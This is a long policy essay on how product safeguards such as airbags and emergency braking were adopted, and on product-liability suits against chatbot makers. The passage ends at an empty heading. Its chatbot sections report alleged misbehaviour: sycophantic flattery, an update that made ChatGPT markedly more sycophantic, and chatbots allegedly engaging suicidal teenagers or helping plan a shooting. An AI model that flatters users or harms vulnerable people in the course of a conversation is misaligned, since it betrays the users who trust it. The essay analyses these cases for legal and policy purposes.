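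Eaton showed its airbag system to NHTSA in 1968. The agency issued its first notice, "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", in the summer of 1969, proposing passive protection by January 1972. Independent researchers thought airbags were promising but not ready. Car makers supported the idea and asked for more testing.

After Nixon's intervention, the makers also went to court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could require technology that was not yet fully developed. But the judges also found that the agency had specified its test dummy too poorly. The dummy's neck was not flexible enough and NHTSA had set no specific criteria for building its head, so two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. NHTSA had to adopt a better dummy, developed largely by General Motors, before it could enforce the rule.

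Some airbags reached the road anyway. Ford built a fleet of Mercurys with airbags, and the insurer Allstate bought some of the cars. General Motors built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in 1973, then offered them on some large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs. It could make 100,000 a year but sold only 10,243 between 1974 and 1976.

These sales are a poor measure of what buyers wanted. The oil crisis had hurt demand for large cars, and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter found that dealers discouraged customers who asked about airbags. The company's president later admitted that it "didn't really push" them. Consultants hired by NHTSA, however, found no lack of commitment among senior management and blamed dealers and the worries of buyers. Price clearly mattered. In the company's survey of Oldsmobile buyers, about a third were very interested in an airbag at $100, but only 1% were at $300.

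William Coleman, the transportation secretary, decided in December 1976 that airbags worked, could be made at reasonable cost and would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. He still refused to require them, because he feared that the public would reject them as it had rejected the interlock and that Congress would veto the requirement. Instead he persuaded carmakers to sell a few hundred thousand cars with airbags or other passive protection, but they insisted on a right to withdraw if the government proposed a new rule. His successor, Brock Adams, proposed one within months. In June 1977 Adams ordered passive protection in new cars, starting with large 1982 models, and Congress let the rule stand.

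### The 1981 rescission and State Farm

Adams's rule was a performance standard, so makers could meet it with automatic belts, which wrapped around a person when the door closed and were cheaper than airbags. By 1981 makers planned to use them in about 99% of new cars, mostly in versions the owner could detach.

Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA under President Reagan, cancelled the rule that October. He reasoned that once people had detached an automatic belt, they would use it no more than an ordinary one, so buyers might pay a billion dollars a year for little benefit. The agency had estimated that use of the new belts could be from 15% to 60%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist hired by insurers, assumed 60% and found the rule was worth billions.

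The insurer State Farm sued. Insurers had come to support airbags partly because crash costs were rising while regulators held down premiums. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency had not considered. The Court wrote that the makers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

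Five justices also rejected Peck's reasoning about belts. They reasoned that people should use automatic belts more than ordinary ones, because an automatic belt stays on unless someone takes the trouble to undo it. The other four thought Peck had explained this part adequately, and added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the old one.

The Court required agencies to give a reasoned explanation before revoking a safety rule, but it did not order airbags. An agency needs less justification for declining to issue a rule. That difference probably helped the CPSC when it dropped its table saw rule, which had only been proposed.

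### The 1984 compromise and the makers' change of sides

Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second transportation secretary, made the decision in July 1984. Her rule required passive protection in 10% of 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and all 1990 models. Makers got extra credit for cars that used something other than automatic belts. But the whole requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed belt-use laws that met federal conditions.

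This gave car makers a reason to lobby for belt laws, and they spent heavily to do so. Most states passed one, but many of the laws didn't meet the federal conditions, so the passive protection rule also stayed in force. The makers' attempt to avoid airbags may have saved more lives than the airbags did. Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012 and frontal airbags saved 2,930.

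Meanwhile, some makers were finding that airbags sold cars. Mercedes-Benz announced in 1983 that it would offer them in the United States, calling them a "supplemental restraint system" to make clear that people still needed belts, and perhaps also to protect itself against lawsuits. Ford agreed to build 5,000 Tempos with driver airbags for the federal government. Chrysler, by then run by Iacocca, made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars by the 1990 model year and advertised them.

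Makers had opposed the rule because of cost and doubts about the technology, and Albaum thinks General Motors may also have feared liability. He says makers changed their minds in the early 1990s mainly because driver airbags strongly appealed to buyers. Buyers who had to get some kind of passive protection preferred airbags to automatic belts because they thought airbags were safer. Airbags then spread through much of Europe, Canada and Australia because customers asked for them. Albaum worked for an insurer that supported airbags and sat on the board of the insurers' institute, but he gives the market more credit than a simple case for regulation would. Still, the rule had pushed makers to put enough airbags on the road for buyers to judge them.

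In December 1991 Congress went further and required airbags specifically, for both the driver and the front passenger. All new cars had to have them from September 1, 1997, and all new light trucks a year later.

### Lives saved and lives lost

ABC 17 News' *How vehicle safety regulations have changed over the past 50 years* gives NHTSA's estimate that airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017. The agency has also attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in otherwise survivable crashes. Children accounted for 104 of the first 175 deaths it identified, up to 2000. Many of the others killed were small adults sitting close to the steering wheel.

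Airbags therefore saved about 170 people for each one they killed. Most of those saved were adults, but early passenger airbags probably did more harm than good for children in the front seat.

The makers had warned about this. In 1971, after tests on baboons, General Motors raised the danger to people sitting too close to an airbag. Supporters of airbags played it down. In 1975 the insurers' institute observed 4,602 children in cars and found only 123, or 2.7%, sitting where an expanding bag would hit them early. Even that small share would amount to many children across a whole country over many years. Adams's department predicted in 1977 that any injuries from airbags would be minor or moderate. The makers were right about the danger, although they had also used it as a reason for delay and had not solved it by the time they sold passenger airbags in large numbers.

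The federal test made the problem worse by favouring powerful bags, because a car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. Most of the children who died were unbelted, wrongly belted or in rear-facing infant seats in the front. Safety groups and makers urged parents to put children in the back. In 1997 NHTSA allowed an easier test so that makers could reduce the force of the bags, and most did so for their 1998 models. Nearly 90% of the deaths up to 2008 involved vehicles made before that change. Congress ordered a fuller redesign in 1998, and between 2003 and 2006 makers phased in bags that inflate more gently or switch off when sensors detect a child in the passenger seat.

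The early forecasts of benefits were also far too high. Coleman had expected airbags to save 12,000 lives a year, four times Kahane's figure for 2012. Much of the difference comes from seat belts. Coleman assumed about 20% of people would wear them, but 86% did by 2012, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. NHTSA had an early internal warning in April 1976, when Kahane calculated that four deaths in the first 89 airbag deployments were more than the agency's estimate of 55% effectiveness implied. The agency did not release his analysis for several years.

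### Geier v. American Honda

In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC, and was seriously hurt even though she was wearing her seat belt. She sued Honda, arguing that the car's design was defective because it had no airbag.

Honda had complied with Dole's rule, which required passive protection in only 10% of 1987 models. Geier relied on a clause in the 1966 Act saying that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a maker from liability under ordinary injury law. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. The majority accepted that the clause preserves lawsuits in general, but held that it does not preserve those that conflict with the purpose of a federal rule. Dole had deliberately given makers a choice of devices and time to introduce them, partly to avoid another public backlash. Letting a state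 court hold Honda liable for not choosing airbags would in effect have forced makers to install them at once.

The dissenters thought the 10% figure was a minimum, and that a jury expecting more would not undermine it. Their reading fits the clause better, but the majority's reading fits what Dole was trying to do.

Under the ruling, a rule intended to speed up a safeguard could also protect makers who had not yet adopted it from lawsuits. The Court narrowed this protection in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A federal standard let makers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats, but the Court found that giving makers this choice was not an important aim of the standard, so it allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.

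### Automatic emergency braking in 2026

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. This time makers accepted the safeguard early. In 2016, 20 of them promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to install it on at least 95% of their vehicles, in two stages ending in 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have kept the promise, years before any federal requirement takes effect.

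The automakers had promised fairly little, however. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. The federal standard NHTSA issued in 2024 requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Many current systems do far more than the 2016 test required, partly because the insurers' institute raised the requirements for its published ratings.

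Large makers have until September 2029 to meet the federal standard for automatic emergency braking. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031 for large makers and 2032 for small ones. It explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason could cause a crash and turn drivers against the system.

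*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and safety groups. The coalition called the delay unnecessary and "particularly confounding", because the department seeking it is also speeding up approval of self-driving cars that rely on automatic braking.

ABC 17 News reports that the government expected the 2024 rule to save 360 lives a year. If that figure is right once nearly every car complies, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if makers improve their systems before the deadline. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the change.

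## How long each safeguard took and which pressure did the work

Automatic braking may not be required in the United States until 2031. That would still be quicker than airbags, which took 29 years to go from a working system to a requirement on all new cars. Refrigerator doors that open from inside took two or three years. In the table, "by" before a date means that something had happened by then, perhaps much earlier, so a delay counted from that date is a minimum.

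| Safeguard | Hazard documented | First worked | First on sale | Compulsory on nearly all new units | Adoption delay (years) | Delay from documented hazard (years) | Toll around the time of action | Last pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering column (cars) | 1952 | By 1967 models | By 1967 models | Jan 1968 | 1 or more | About 16 | 53,000 road deaths (1966) | Federal rule |
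| Refrigerator door that opens from inside | 1940s | About 1956 | About 1956 | Oct 1958 | 2–3 | 9–18 | Dozens of child deaths over two decades | Act of Congress |
| Mower blade stop | By 1973 | By 1980 | By 1980 | June 1982 | 2 or more | 9 or more | 77,000 blade injuries a year | Federal rule |
| Microwave door interlocks | By 1971 | By 1971 | By 1971 | Oct 1971 | At most 4 for countertop ovens | Unknown | Few known injuries | Federal rule |
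| Garage door that reverses on contact | By 1982 | By 1982 | By 1982 | Jan 1991 | About 9 or more | About 9 or more | About 4 child deaths a year | Act of Congress |
| Front lap belts | 1952 | By 1956 | By 1956 | Jan 1968 (standard equipment from 1964) | 12 or more | About 16 | 38,000 road deaths (1961) | State laws, then federal rule |
| Electronic stability control | Unknown | By 1997 | 1997 | 2012 models | About 15 | Unknown | No comparable figure | Federal rule |
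| Airbags (cars) | 1952 | 1968 | 1973 | Sept 1997 | 29 | 45 | 12,000 preventable deaths a year (1976 forecast) | Act of Congress |
| Seat-belt interlock | 1952 | By 1973 | 1973 | Aug 1973, **reversed** Oct 1974 | Short | About 21 | No comparable figure | Federal rule |
| Automatic emergency braking | Unknown | By 2016 | By 2016 | Sept 2029, **unfinished** | 13 or more | Unknown | 360 preventable deaths a year (forecast) | Makers' promise and ratings |
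| Flesh detection on table saws | Before 1999 | 1999 | 2004 | No date, **unfinished** | 27 so far | More than 27 so far | 30,000 emergency cases a year | Federal proposal, withdrawn 2025 |
| Heater tip-over switch | By 1986 | By 1987 | By 1987 | Dec 2028, **unfinished** | Almost 42 | 42 or more | 70 deaths a year (all portable heaters) | Voluntary standard |

An average of the finished cases would be too short, because the slowest safeguards are the likeliest to be unfinished.

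Some of the quick cases look much slower when counted from the first documented injuries. The delay for the steering column grows from about a year to about 16, because the Cornell researchers had linked deaths to steering assemblies in 1952. The delay for the mower's blade stop grows from at least two years to at least nine. The delay for heaters hardly changes, since the switch was already known when the CPSC made its 1986 fire estimate. Adoption looks quick partly because the adoption delay leaves out the years before the safeguard was invented. Invention was slow because makers had little reason to look for a safeguard that nobody was asking for.

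In all eight finished cases, the final pressure came from a legislature or a regulator, not a verdict. This is partly a matter of definition, because a jury can't order every maker to fit a safeguard. Lawsuits could still have provided much of the earlier pressure.

### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that lawsuits add much safety to products that sell in large numbers. They argue that liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already bring about, and they weigh that benefit against its cost. For every dollar that reaches an injured person, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more useful for products that few people buy, such as space heaters from a small local maker, which reporters and regulators would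 probably overlook. They also think it is more useful when a product hurts bystanders, who can't punish the maker by shopping elsewhere.

Their evidence comes mainly from three industries in which lawsuits became far more common:

- Makers of small aircraft saw their liability costs rise from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before.
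- Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced about two suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same.
- For cars, John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also studied five safety problems closely, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. In none was liability necessary for the improvement, though it may have hastened some.

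Law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, which called aircraft and vaccines odd choices. An aeroplane needs much the same engineering to fly at all as to fly safely, and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs. They also cited a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives at large firms, which found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often didn't make clear what to change. And because lawsuits, news coverage and regulation feed one another, we can't assume that news coverage and regulation would stay the same without lawsuits.

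In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) denied wanting to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They added that their critics had cited no study showing that product liability had reduced accident rates.

That was a fair point, but the early studies could easily have missed a real effect. If defective products cause 5% of accidents and lawsuits prevent a fifth of those, total accidents fall by 1%, which would be very hard to see in national figures.

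Better evidence comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 mass litigations. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the companies being sued became about 40% less likely to introduce new devices of the kind in dispute. The devices they did introduce during and after the litigation had fewer reports of injury and death. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of the drop. They suspect that companies put off redesigns because an injured person's lawyer can present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. Stephen Gass said the saw makers had much the same fear.

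Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, came closer to isolating the effect of liability. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved some low-risk devices into its least regulated category, their makers no longer needed its clearance before selling them, but they also could no longer defend themselves in court by saying they had complied with the stricter rules. Reports of serious harm fell compared with similar devices that had not moved. The improvement was mostly among larger companies, which have more to lose in court than a small firm that can go bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after the defence had disappeared, had no detectable effect on safety. This makes liability a likely cause of the earlier improvement, at least for mature devices with well-understood risks.

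Too much liability may work against safety. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product research and more new products among manufacturers, while very high costs were associated with less of both. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Kip Viscusi later reached a mixed verdict on liability in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, partly because courts make large and unpredictable awards from which manufacturers can learn little about which design to choose. More research also doesn't guarantee adoption. The saw makers ran a joint research venture on blade safety while nearly all their saws lacked flesh detection.

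Together, these studies suggest that lawsuits can improve safety when the maker expects to pay for much of the harm and can afford to. Saw makers had the money, but the known verdicts were tiny compared with the cost of changing every saw.

### Did rules cause adoption or ratify it?

A rule that arrives after most makers have adopted a safeguard may only require what they were doing anyway. Market forces helped to spread stability control, as Polinsky and Shavell note, but mostly among buyers of more expensive vehicles, so the rule probably mattered more to people buying cheap cars.

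Steering columns offer a cleaner test, because the standard left out light trucks until 1981 and some makers waited until then to improve the columns in their trucks. Without the rule, improvements to some cars might have taken as long. Some makers moved early, but they already knew that federal purchasing requirements and national standards were coming, so their example doesn't prove that the market was enough.

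Comparisons between places can help to separate a rule from everything else that changed at the time. The usual calculation is

effect of the rule = change in injuries where it applied − change in injuries where it did not

Comparing places with and without a rule works only if the rule doesn't affect the places without it, but product rules often do. New York's 1961 seat-belt law led carmakers to change their cars across the country, so a comparison of New York with other states would have found almost no effect. Airbags spread in Europe through customer demand, which Albaum attributes to good experience in the United States that the American rule had helped to create. A comparison of America with Europe could miss that influence and suggest that the American rule was unnecessary.

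The same objection applies to a study of liability by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which Viscusi cites. They found that limits on lawsuits led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting traffic deaths, between 1981 and 2000. Their explanation is that liability raises the price of goods and services that make people safer, so people use less of them. That may be right, but a company that sells the same heater in every state won't redesign it when one state caps damages, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability improves designs.

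State comparisons work better for laws about behaviour, such as those that fine people for not wearing seat belts. For designs, it is usually better to compare kinds of product, as Rogers did, or model years, as Charles Kahane did with steering columns. Minnesota's table saw bill could provide a test if it passed, makers kept selling ordinary saws elsewhere, and Minnesotans didn't buy those saws in neighbouring states. Someone would also have to count the injuries separately, because the CPSC's hospital sample has on average only about two hospitals in each state it covers.

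Publicity is another pressure whose effect is easy to mistake for that of a rule or a lawsuit. In late 2009, the press reported widely on CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that the coverage led to new risk-reducing technology and more new products.

### Remembered cases are not a random sample

The CPSC has listed more than 15,000 consumer products it regulates. The few in the table are there because people sued over them, held hearings about them or wrote their histories. A safeguard that every maker added within a year leaves much less of a record. The table therefore probably overstates how long safeguards usually take and how often legal pressure is needed.

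There is also a bias in the other direction. If nobody built a safeguard against a hazard, or an inventor gave up before selling one, people kept getting hurt but there is no adoption delay to measure. It is hard to say which bias is larger. A fairer study would start from injuries, for example by drawing fifty CPSC product codes at random and tracing what manufacturers did about each hazard.

Hand-picked cases can disprove sweeping claims. Table saws show that a working safeguard doesn't always spread by itself, and stability control shows that makers don't always wait to be ordered to add one. But a single case can't establish a general rule, as Albaum says of his own history of the airbag, and a dozen cases chosen for their notoriety are only slightly better evidence for one.

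### Seven conditions that helped

With that caution, the cases suggest seven conditions that favoured a safeguard. Whether AI meets them is a separate question.

1. The hazard was narrow. One change to refrigerator doors dealt with the danger of suffocation. Heater fires start in many ways, and a tip-over switch prevents only some of them.
2. Someone could count the injuries. The estimate of 77,000 blade injuries a year gave the CPSC a benefit to weigh against the cost of a safer mower. Counts matter to lawsuits too. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some device makers file reports of harm in a database that the public couldn't see, and it collected 5.8 million of them. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden ones did.
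3. Investigators could trace the harm to a design feature. Kahane could measure the effect of the new steering column because it protected only drivers.
4. Engineers could test the safer design. Airbags show what happens otherwise, because a court held up the rule until NHTSA had a reliable crash dummy.
5. Someone could sue the maker or give it orders. The privity doctrine, which Rothstein and Coleman trace to an English case of 1842, long protected makers from most people their products injured. New York's highest court made an exception for falsely labelled poison ten years after that case, but it took until 1916 to extend the principle to cars. Uncertified heaters from distant online sellers still largely escape this kind of pressure.
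6. The product stayed as its maker sold it. Microwave interlocks are hard to defeat, whereas saw owners take off their guards and many drivers disconnected their seat-belt interlocks.
7. The accidents were small enough for society to survive the delay. At about 30,000 a year, table saws have sent roughly 800,000 Americans to emergency departments since flesh detection first worked. They were hurt one at a time, and the country can still decide to require the safeguard.

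A safeguard could succeed without meeting every condition. Microwave ovens, for example, got their interlocks before anyone had a useful injury count. Flesh detection met most of the conditions but did not become mandatory, largely because of its price, its patents and the CPSC's duty to defer to an adequate voluntary standard.

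## Can liability law tie harm from AI to a design and a maker?

Courts could hold saw and car makers responsible because plaintiffs could identify a part of the product and the company that designed it. People suing over chatbots are trying to do the same, and they have made real progress. A federal judge has treated a chatbot app as a product, two companies have agreed to settle, and developers added safeguards soon after the first suits. But the main cases have settled or are still pending, so the hardest question, whether a particular design caused a death, remains open.

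### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with characters played by an AI model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of its characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed an earlier chatbot.

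In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's account was true, so she made no finding about what caused the death.

Conway separated what the characters wrote from how the company built the app. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and have rejected product claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim over a Lyft app that allegedly distracted a driver. Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems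 or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* takes the broad view in its title, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* keeps Conway's condition that the defect must lie in the design. The narrower reading is right because her ruling includes that condition. The ruling was also a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

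The condition will be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. An AI's human mannerisms are also a design choice, but users encounter them only as words, so the same sentence can be both the alleged defect and expression.

Garcia also made progress in holding several companies to account. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied the specialised chips that ran it. Conway allowed her to sue Google as a component maker, much as someone might sue the supplier of a faulty brake. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, because its own employees had warned about the risks of such chatbots. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider Google's evidence about what it did after those warnings.

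On January 7, 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case before a jury heard it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit. The settlement suggests that the companies took the risk of a trial seriously, but it sets no precedent.

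### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years, and that he had broken its terms of use.

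On February 3, 2026, a judge coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. Five of the first eight suits were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

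The plaintiffs blame features that OpenAI could change:

- a memory that stores intimate details between conversations,
- human-like expressions of empathy,
- sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and
- prompts that keep the conversation going.

This list is the best evidence that lawyers can connect harm from a chatbot to its design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings.

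Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a different kind of claim when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, on ten counts under consumer protection law (Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026)). OpenAI tried to keep the case in federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September. Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

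Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that can prove deception may not have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that one of its features killed anyone. But a company could respond by promising less and leaving the design alone, unless a court orders specific safeguards.

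### What the companies changed

Developers responded to the suits much faster than saw makers did.

| Safeguard | Date | Time since the first suit | Time since the chatbot's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: separate model for teenagers | Dec 2024 | 7 weeks | 27 months |
| Character.AI: activity reports for parents | Mar 2025 | 5 months | 30 months |
| ChatGPT: parental controls | Sept 2025 | 5 weeks | 34 months |
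| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Nov 2025 | 13 months | 38 months |
| ChatGPT: software that estimates a user's age | Jan 2026 | 5 months | 38 months |

Garcia's suit was the first over Character.AI, and the Raines' was the first over ChatGPT. The times for these two products are not adoption delays, because other makers could still leave the safeguards out. But a developer can change a chatbot for all its users in a day, so no old versions stay in use.

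Chatbot companies faced political pressure as well as lawsuits. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began questioning companies about chatbots that act as companions, and parents testified in the Senate. In October California passed a law on such chatbots. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors two weeks later, one day after senators proposed a similar ban. The suits probably helped produce this political pressure, so they deserve part of the credit for the safeguards. No one knows whether the safeguards have prevented any deaths.

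Stephen Gass said saw makers feared that adding a safeguard would help people suing over the earlier version. That fear is realistic in California, where the state supreme court held in 1974 that people claiming strict liability may show a jury the improvements a maker made after the injury. OpenAI still introduced parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued it there, which suggests that the fear does not always delay a safeguard.

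### Free speech and platform immunity

If courts treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech, developers could defeat many claims without arguing about design. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive those answers. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they are. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway did not rule that they are unprotected.

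The free-speech group FIRE, in its write-up of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point, because people read a chatbot's answers for their meaning, whoever or whatever composed them. If higher courts agree, claims about what a chatbot wrote will be hard to win. Claims about missing age checks should do better, since they don't depend on the content of any answer.

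Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from suits over material that other people post. It is a poor fit for chatbots such as ChatGPT because they compose their own answers. Plaintiffs are also likely to sue over design features, as they have with social media companies.

### Did the design cause the harm?

Someone suing over a death has to prove that the chatbot's answers contributed to the death and that a design choice contributed to those answers.

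Many people at risk of suicide use chatbots, so a death after using one proves little by itself. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate,

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It could also have prevented some deaths, and no one would sue over those.

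Lawyers suing over chatbots have one advantage over those who sued saw makers, because the conversations are often on record. A transcript can show, for example, that a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in family or repeatedly sent them to a crisis line, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. Researchers have no ready comparison group for chatbot users like the passengers in Charles Kahane's study of steering columns. The closest equivalent would be to compare similar users before and after a change in the model, and the developer holds most of that data. Courts can order the developer to hand over such records, so the exchange of evidence before trial may matter more than any ruling so far.

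### Alternative designs without a line of code

Most states require people who sue over a product's design to identify a safer one, and people suing over a saw can point to a brake. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that when a generative AI system produces something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". National Law Review suggests that the usual design analysis may therefore not fit chatbots.

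It would be a mistake to conclude that there is nothing to compare.

A jury can compare how often two chatbot designs encourage self-harm without knowing why either produced a particular word. The jury in Osorio's case made the same kind of comparison between a saw that had a brake and one that didn't.

Developers can also sometimes trace behaviour to a choice in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The company had not explicitly programmed the model to flatter people, but it identified a likely cause and an alternative, the previous version.

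Many of the proposed alternatives, such as age checks, parental alerts and software that ends a conversation, are separate from the model's inner workings. The Raines argue in their complaint that ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI could have blocked conversations about methods of suicide too. The lyrics example shows that blocking was possible, but it might not have worked as well for suicide, because someone in distress may write indirectly or pretend to be working on a story.

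Safer designs can also do harm. Suppose 1,500 of a million users discuss suicide in a given week, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. If the product responds by displaying a crisis line, the false alarms do little harm. If it calls the police or cuts off the conversation, a jury would have good reason to count them against the design.

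### Does liability punish imperfect safeguards?

Mark Geistfeld's "perfection tax", under which a developer pays for every harmful answer its filter misses, would fall directly on these detectors.

Liability for the harm a filter misses discourages developers from installing one only if they would pay less without it. For example, if a chatbot would cause $100 million of harm a year and a $10 million filter would prevent 90% of it, a developer that installs the filter and pays for the remaining harm spends $20 million in total. It will still install the filter if it would otherwise owe $100 million, and will leave it out only if courts would charge it less than $20 million for having none. That could happen if injured people had to prove a better design to win a case about a missing filter, but not one about an imperfect filter.

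Courts can avoid the problem by treating both situations as design questions. The developer would then be liable for a miss only if a reasonable alternative design would have caught it. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under that test, a developer could protect itself by disclosing how often its filter fails, which is close to what Geistfeld proposes.

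John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST, objects to strict liability more generally. He argues that courts see the injuries AI causes but not its diffuse benefits, so they could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a stronger argument against making developers pay for all harm than against making them pay only for harm that a reasonable design would have prevented.

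### When the user harms someone else

Some of the newest suits concern people who never used the chatbot. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. One of the twelve coordinated California cases comes from the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself.

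Courts are usually reluctant to make a manufacturer pay for a customer's deliberate crime. But a chatbot company, unlike a saw maker, may hold a written record of the customer's plan as it develops. The Florida State suit includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for handing a dangerous object to a person they should know will misuse it. To win on that claim, the widow would probably have to show that the messages gave OpenAI enough warning. A duty to act on such warnings would require companies to watch private conversations closely, which they could not do for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

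### The European directive

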